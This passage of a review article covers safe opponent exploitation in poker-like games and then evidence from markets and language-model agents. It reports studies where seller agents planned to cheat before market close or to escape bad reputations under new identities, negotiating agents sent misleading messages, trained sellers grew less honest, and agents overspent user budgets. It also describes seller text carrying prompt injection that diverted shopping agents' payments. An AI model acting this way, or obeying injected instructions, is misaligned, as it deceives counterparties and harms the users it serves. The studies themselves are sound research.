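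In rock-paper-scissors, with a model that always plays rock, the results are as follows.

| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ (equilibrium) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $p = 1$ (best response) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

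At $p = 0.5$, the agent stops playing scissors, the one move that loses to rock, but still plays rock often enough to punish an opponent who switches to scissors. This earns more than the coin toss and risks less. Accepting the first third of a point of risk raises the gain by two thirds of a point, while accepting the remaining two thirds adds only another third.

The right $p$ also depends on how large the opponent's mistake is. If the modelled opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the restricted response is still equilibrium play at $p = 0.5$ and changes only when $p$ passes 2/3.

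Johanson and colleagues similarly found in poker that giving up a little profit against the model greatly reduced exploitability. They then chose $p$ for each program so that the response was exploitable by about 100 millibets a hand. The last two columns show each response's average result against all eight opponents, against whom the equilibrium strategy averaged 56.

| Program modelled | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins | Restricted response wins | Best response, all opponents | Restricted response, all opponents |
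|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The restricted responses won far more from the two weakest programs than equilibrium play did, and none of them lost more than 45 a hand to any opponent. But against the seven opponents other than A60, the restricted response to A60 averaged only about 7, compared with about 51 for the equilibrium strategy.

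A program rarely faces an opponent it has already modelled. Johanson and colleagues therefore built an adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses during 1,000-hand matches. It won more than the equilibrium strategy did against two competition programs that nobody had modelled. A similar player using four best responses did badly against them.

However, Johanson and colleagues computed the 100-millibet limit in a simplified game with about $6.45 \times 10^9$ states, and they note that exploitability may differ in the full game, which has about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states.

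### Trusting the model only where there are data

The theorem about restricted responses compares how strategies perform against the model, not against the real opponent. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this matters by modelling Orange, an overly aggressive poker program. Even after a million observed games, raising $p$ far enough made the response perform worse against the real Orange, although its performance against the model kept improving. With fewer than 100,000 games, a higher $p$ made the response more exploitable and less profitable.

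Observing Orange play against itself did not help at all. Orange never reached some situations in those games, so the model assumed by default that the opponent would call in them. The agent then tried to exploit a weakness that Orange did not have.

Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data-biased response, replaces the single $p$ with a separate probability for each decision point $I$, based on the number of times $n_I$ that the agent has seen the opponent act there. One version is

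$$p(I) = p_{\max} \cdot \frac{n_I}{s + n_I}$$

With $p_{\max} = 1$ and $s = 1$, the probability is 0 with no observations, 1/2 after one and 0.9 after nine. Where the agent has no data, it plans for the worst case, so it needs no default guess about the opponent. This formula provably gives the best worst-case payoff over a set of prior beliefs about the opponent, where $s$ limits how strong those beliefs can be.

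This version did not overfit even at $p_{\max} = 1$, and neither did two others that gave the model full weight only after about ten observations. A version that gave full weight to a single observation did overfit. With only 100 or 1,000 games of data, a version that increased the model's weight steadily over the first ten observations gained almost nothing, but it risked very little as long as $p_{\max}$ was below 1. It could also use records of Orange playing itself, though it did better with more varied games.

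*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real one with high probability, which makes the agent safe with high probability. This safety presumably lapses if the opponent changes strategy after the agent has narrowed the set.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

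Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee itself at least the value of the game on average. They had conjectured in 2011 that this was impossible. In their method, an opponent makes a "gift" when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, and so loses more than it had to. The agent keeps a running total $k$ of these gifts and never plays a strategy whose exploitability exceeds $k$.

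Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against equilibrium play. An agent that starts with $k = 0$ must play the equilibrium strategy, earns exactly 0 on average whatever the opponent does, and so never has anything to risk. (McCracken and Bowling's agent can exploit opponents in this game only because of the allowance $f$.)

Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which gives the agent 1 point. After one forfeit, $k$ is 1, and an agent that expects rock can play paper with probability 1 in the next round. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent loses only the point it was given.

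In poker, the agent sees what the opponent did with one hand of cards and has to guess what it would have done otherwise. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, set out how the rule handles this:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, \tau_t) - v$$

Here $\tau_t$ is an imaginary opponent that takes the observed action with the observed cards and plays as well as possible everywhere else. This may undercount the opponent's mistakes, but on average it never overcounts them.

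Jeary and Turrini tested versions of the rule in six-card Kuhn poker, a game with one card each and a single round of betting, over matches of 1,000 hands. The first player loses an average of 0.061 a hand when both players play optimally. Playing first against a random opponent, the equilibrium strategy averaged 0.141 a hand and the agent that risked its gifts averaged 0.270. Another opponent played randomly for 100 hands and then best-responded for the other 900. Against this opponent, the agent that risked its gifts still did slightly better, averaging −0.035 compared with −0.041 for the equilibrium strategy.

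The original rule needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a large game. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts from. The crudest strategy they tried, adapted from a three-card game, has a worst case of −0.098. Their rule raised its average against the random opponent from 0.036 to 0.481, more than the agent with the near-exact strategy earned. The lower worst case helps to explain this, because the rule counts more of the agent's winnings as gifts and lets it risk them, but it also gives the agent a weaker guarantee.

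### Checking each strategy before playing it

The methods so far get their safety from the way they construct a response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead measure the worst-case loss of each finished strategy before the agent plays it. Their poker agent works as follows:

1. **Detection:** it sorts the opponent's actions into 12 kinds of situation, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, and puts a confidence interval around the frequency of each action. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them. It acts on a deviation only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
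2. **Modelling:** it assumes the smallest deviation inside the interval. If equilibrium play raises 20 per cent of the time and the interval for the opponent runs from 35 to 55 per cent, the model adds 15 percentage points.
3. **Response:** it computes data-biased responses to this model, trying different values of $p$.
4. **Certification:** it computes a best response to each complete candidate strategy. If that best response would win more than a fixed budget, the agent discards the candidate.

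The last step does not use the opponent model, so a mistaken model can reduce the agent's profit but cannot push its expected loss per hand over the budget by more than a small numerical error.

Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand and an ante of 1 chip. It played 800-hand matches against 24 flawed opponents. Half made one or two glaring blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match and the most exploitable strategy each method used.

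| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not certified |
| Simple mixing | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays an equilibrium strategy, tests suspected weaknesses in a tenth of the hands, and switches to a full best response once the tests have proved profitable. The certified agent gained 6.2 times as much as this rule, but the rule is a weak baseline. It often kept giving up winnings to run tests without ever learning enough to act, and it lost money to three opponents.

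Simple mixing, which plays a best response to the same model half the time and equilibrium otherwise, gained slightly more than the certified agent, but one of its strategies had an exploitability 13.6 times the budget. A best response to a nearly sound opponent is an extreme strategy, and mixing keeps half of its exploitability. Fixing $p$ at 0.5 stayed within the budget and gained almost as much as the certified agent, but the method did not guarantee that it would stay within the budget. In a smaller set of tests, fixing $p$ at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 per cent. The check is therefore useful mainly for ensuring that the agent stays within the budget, rather than for increasing its gains. The certified agent gained only about 18 per cent of what it would have earned with full knowledge of its opponents.

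This assurance matters most against an opponent that deliberately deceives the agent. Li and Huang built an opponent that showed a large weakness, waited for the agent to respond to it, and then best-responded to the agent's new strategy. The certified agent lost 0.009 chips a hand on average, while an agent with the same detector but no budget lost 1.25.

The budget applies to each hand separately, so a perfect adversary could in theory take up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule avoids this cumulative loss because it risks only what the opponent has already given away.

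#### Too few hands to be sure

Small deviations take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, detecting the change takes around 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. With a detector designed for longer matches, the agent acted against one of the 12 slightly flawed opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The check limits losses but does not guarantee gains, and the agent lost about 0.002 chips a hand to two of those seven, well within the budget.

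An agent can also miss large blunders that rarely occur. In a bigger version of Leduc, a best response would have won at least 1.3 chips a hand from each of three opponents. The certified agent won nothing from them in 800 hands, because the situation in which they blundered was too rare for it to collect enough evidence.

### Larger games and more players

Leduc hold'em has only 288 distinct decision points, so computing a best response to a candidate strategy takes about 3 milliseconds. In games too large for this, training an attacker as Timbers and colleagues do cannot replace the computation, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability and a safety check needs an upper bound. Li and Huang leave reliable approximate checks to future work.

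Programs for large games often look only a limited number of moves ahead, which restricts both exploitation and safety. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* points out that such a program can't exploit mistakes the opponent makes beyond the point where its search stops. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) suggests a looser standard for games where computing an exact equilibrium is infeasible: exploiting an opponent should not leave the agent more exploitable than it already was.

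With three or more players, even equilibrium play is no longer safe. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and whoever differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. If everyone tosses a fair coin, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and each averages 0. But if two players always show the same side as each other, a third who tosses a coin differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. If the two also pick their shared side at random, no strategy lets the third player avoid this average loss. Jeary and Turrini note that it is still an open question which strategy should count as optimal, even in very small games of this kind.

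*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to several players and to general-sum games by assuming that each opponent behaves as modelled with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. This gives the agent a reasonable strategy but does not guarantee a minimum payoff comparable to the value of a two-player zero-sum game.

In general-sum games, even with two players, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee an agent its equilibrium payoff. In Garrido-Merchán's shared-payoff game, every pair of matching choices is an equilibrium, but an agent that plays its part of one while its partner plays its part of another can receive −20. Low swap regret offers some protection by limiting what an opponent can gain from manipulating the agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can lose.

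The agent can still work out the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, but that may be a poor target. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that secures this payoff in every round must always defect, so it never learns whether its partner would reciprocate cooperation. Cooperating once, in the first round, would risk only one point.

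## What has been seen in markets and among language-model agents?

Most of the attacks so far took place in games whose rules and payoffs the researchers knew exactly. In a market, payoffs depend on customers, two rivals can both gain at the customers' expense, and outsiders rarely see what a firm's software does. Most of the evidence about markets therefore comes from simulations and experiments with language models, and only a little comes from live trading.

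### Pricing against a rival's algorithm

Many online sellers leave their prices to software. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, simulated what a competitor could gain by modelling such a program. Two firms sell the same product and set a price between 0 and 1 in each round. One of them, the rival, uses a Q-learning program that trained against a copy of itself and then stopped learning. Its next price depends only on the two current prices. The attack works as follows:

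1. The attacker varies its own price and records how the rival responds to each pair of prices, until it has seen every pair it can reach. This took at most 1,753 rounds.
2. With this map of the rival's rule, the attacker can work out where any sequence of its own prices would lead. It searches for the repeating sequence that earns the most.
3. It steers the market to that sequence and stays there.

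Rocher and colleagues tested the attack on three Q-learning programs from earlier research, each in a market with different customers. The table shows average profits per round.

| Rival's program | Customers | Rival's profit under attack | Attacker's profit | Each firm's profit if the attacker shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | All buy from the cheaper firm | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
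| Klein | As above, but fewer buy at high prices | 0 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | Some buy from the dearer firm | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

The paper's example of a drug that costs €1 to supply illustrates the first row. The attacker charges €16 and the rival €21, so all 100 buyers go to the attacker. It makes a profit of €1,500 and the rival makes nothing.

A firm that makes no profit will soon change its software. When the rival retrained, it restored its profits, and repeated rounds of attack and retraining slowly lowered profits overall. An attacker may therefore prefer to keep the rival profitable, as in the last column. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion. In the drug example, both firms then charge €16 and make €750 each. Buyers pay €16 whether or not the rival profits, instead of the €1 they would pay if competition pushed the price down to cost. The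 researchers also tested a version of the attack that kept the rival's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level, and the attacker still earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 in the three markets.

The rival's weakness is that it implicitly modelled its opponent as a copy of itself and set its prices accordingly. The evidence comes only from a simulation and depends on the rival having stopped learning.

Algorithms that never stop learning can also lead to high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that if one firm uses a no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least what random pricing would bring, prices in a variety of settings end up near the monopoly level, and both firms gain. This outcome can be an equilibrium even when the first firm's algorithm has no swap regret. Low swap regret stops an opponent from gaining more than its Stackelberg value, but it does not protect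 customers from high prices.

In a laboratory experiment, *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) found that an extortion algorithm could force human competitors to collude.

In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a book, *The Making of a Fly*, up to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon, with no attacker involved. One program always charged 1.270589 times the other seller's price, and the second kept following it upwards. If the second had matched the first, a $50 book would have passed $23 million after 55 rounds. According to Rocher and colleagues, each program set its price as if the other's would not change. They suggest that an attacker could have steered such a program towards the highest price customers would pay.

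If rivals can exploit a firm's Q-learning program, the firm has a reason not to use it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports an argument that Q-learning may not be a stable choice, because a rational firm would switch to a strategy that exploits its rival's algorithm during training.

### Fake orders

Financial exchanges publish a limit order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Some trading programs treat it as evidence of what other traders intend. For instance, these programs predict that the price will fall if there are many more offers to sell than to buy.

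Spoofing exploits this inference. Suppose the order book shows offers to buy 500 shares and offers to sell 500. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places a small genuine buy order, then fake orders to sell 4,500 shares, priced slightly too high for anyone to accept at once. A common measure of imbalance, buy volume minus sell volume divided by their sum, drops from 0 to about −0.82. Programs that rely on this measure predict a fall in price and sell. The spoofer buys from them and then cancels the fake orders. The deception has a cost, as in the security games, because someone may accept a fake order before the spoofer withdraws it.

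*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded on the gap between the market price and their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Spoofing, or placing fake orders, harmed the fast traders. Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit, while smaller ones drew a weaker response and earned the spoofer less.

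These traders could have protected themselves by ignoring the order book, but they would have lost useful information. In simulations published in 2017, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman compared traders who learned from the order book with traders who ignored it. Traders did better by learning from the book when there was no spoofer. When a spoofer was present, fewer traders chose to learn from it. In most of the simulated markets, some still did because the information was worth more to them than they occasionally lost by being misled, so those markets could still be manipulated.

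Spoofing also happens in live markets. In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted the trader Michael Coscia, whose program had placed large futures orders that he intended to cancel, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, so prosecutors do not have to prove what other programs inferred from the orders. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that spoofing is profitable and destabilising, and that it is more likely when trading is busy.

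Spoofing has the clearest cause of all the failures in this section. The victims model the other traders, but they assume that the orders they see are sincere.

### Shopping agents and manipulative sellers

A shopping agent built on a language model also has to interpret what sellers choose to show it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The agents search, exchange messages, make proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

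In one set of tests, a business used five tricks in its own description: fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two kinds of prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. The weaker injection was an instruction to always choose this business. The stronger one was a fake emergency alert with an instruction not to contact its competitors.

Shopping agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all attempts at manipulation. Those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. When the agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

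These tricks exploit different weaknesses. An agent that believes in a fake award has a poor model of the counterparty, because it treats an advertiser's claim as honest evidence, much as a trading program treats a fake order. Prompt injection works when the agent obeys text in its input. A better prediction of the seller's behaviour would not help an agent that takes the seller's text for an order from its own operator. (This distinction is an inference from how the tricks work, since the study did not measure what the agents believed about the sellers.)

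The most widespread weakness was a bias towards the first proposal, which sellers could exploit without deception. When several businesses made proposals, every model accepted the first to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although in GPT-4.1's best case it was 4.5 times (60 per cent for the first proposal and 13.3 per cent for the third). A seller could therefore gain more from a fast reply than from a better offer. The agents did not wait to compare the sellers, though they may have understood them well.

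When an agent's search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the first proposals to arrive are more likely to be poor when the list is longer.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and resistance to simple tricks seems to be improving. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that the models it tested had basic robustness to obvious contract loopholes, but called for systematic tests with attacks that adapt to the victim. Fixed tricks are a weak test by comparison. KataGo, for example, easily beat ordinary opponents and lost only to an attacker that had practised against it.

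Such attacks have also worked outside simulated markets. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a study in which specially written web pages made search assistants in public use promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as attacks spread, the assistants recommended every product less often, so the sellers faced something like a prisoner's dilemma.

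Seller agents may also look for weaknesses without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market where buyers could judge sellers only by reputation, and probed the sellers' reasoning for signs of planned manipulation. Every seller planned to cheat when the market was about to close, and about 63 per cent planned to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. These figures measure intentions, not completed frauds. A buyer that relies on reputation assumes that a seller will behave as it has before, but this assumption fails when the seller has no future sales to protect.

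### Bargaining between language models

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing what the other side wants gives an agent an advantage in negotiation. Agents built on Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and each agent cared about some terms more than others. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials.

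Agents given the list correctly identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning early in the negotiation. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than in negotiations without a list. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. When both had the list, their combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148 out of a possible 2.

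The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on what either agent valued. Requiring agents to name a concession and a demand before every offer made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The agents therefore had a good model of the counterparty but failed to act on it. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, by contrast, GPT-5.4 played much better once it knew its opponent's true beliefs. In that game, a correct belief about the opponent immediately implies the best move, whereas a negotiator has to turn it into a plan over several rounds.

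*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied how agents haggle when they do or don't know each other's limits. A limit was the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. An informed agent knew the other's limit, while an uninformed one knew only the range it came from. The agents haggled over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. In each round, both sent a message and named a price, and they had a deal as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The same model played both sides, with 80 trials in each condition. The table shows the share of the available gain that informed and uninformed agents captured against an informed opponent.

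| Model | Buyer, informed | Buyer, uninformed | Seller, informed | Seller, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Every model did better in both roles when it had less information. Standard bargaining theory predicts instead that an informed agent facing an uninformed one will take most of the gain.

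Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the agents' opening offers. An uninformed agent starts near the end of the range that suits it, and in about two thirds of trials its first offer was beyond what the other side could accept. Its ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agent, which knows that a deal is possible, makes a more moderate first offer and concedes more. The informed agent's messages were often misleading, scoring 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty on a scale of 0 to 4, but the deception did not win it a better price.

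Like the masked runner, these agents did better with a worse picture of their opponent. However, the result may depend on the experiment's design. The ranges for the two limits never overlapped, so a deal was always possible and a tough opening carried little risk. Each model also faced only itself, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did not show the effect.

#### Practising against a fixed buyer

The same study trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a seller against a fixed, unmodified copy acting as the buyer. This setup closely resembles the attacks on frozen game-playing agents. With one of two training methods, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal. The trained seller also became markedly less honest, although nothing in its reward encouraged deception.

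The buyer could have avoided this loss without a model of the seller by refusing any price above its own limit. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites the same failure in consumer negotiations, where agents exceeded the budgets their users had set. A simple check outside the language model could block such purchases.

Agents built on less capable language models are at a disadvantage even when neither side has been specially trained. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports significant financial losses for users whose agents bargained against stronger ones. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people, too, easily exploited language models through persistence and adversarial prompts.

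### Real goods and unnoticed losses

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a live market. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each an agent and a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

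Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Only one run, which used only Opus, led to real exchanges, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

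The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the run with Haiku.

Haiku may have done worse in this experiment because it misjudged its counterparts or because it was a poorer negotiator in general. Anthropic did not measure what the agents predicted, so the cause is unknown. The company also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

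### What live evidence is missing

Agents that can shop are now available outside experiments. OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to more users on 2 December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that can notice a higher internet bill and look for a better deal. Subscribers in the United States can approve purchases by their Dot through a ChatGPT wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Requiring approval should prevent some obvious mistakes, but it will not help much if users cannot recognise a poor price.

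There is little public data on how much such agents lose to sellers that have learned their habits. There also seems to be no documented case of a firm mapping a competitor's live pricing program and exploiting it as Rocher and colleagues' attacker does. They call for research to measure this harm in real markets, and warn that when firms charge each customer a different price, outside auditors will find the harm harder to detect.

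Firms have several likely reasons not to publish such evidence. A firm that exploits a rival's program would lose its advantage by revealing it, and might attract a competition investigation. Rocher and colleagues think adversarial collusion could fall outside current rules in Europe and the United States, but could also count as an illegal concerted practice or an abuse of a dominant position. A victim that spoke up would reveal its weakness to other attackers. It may also have no losses to report, because adversarial collusion raises its profits.

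Spoofing is better documented partly because exchanges record every order, including cancelled ones, so investigators can reconstruct what happened. Private negotiations leave no comparable public record. Anthropic could measure how much a weaker agent cost its user because it ran the same market four times, but an ordinary shopper sees only the price their own agent got.
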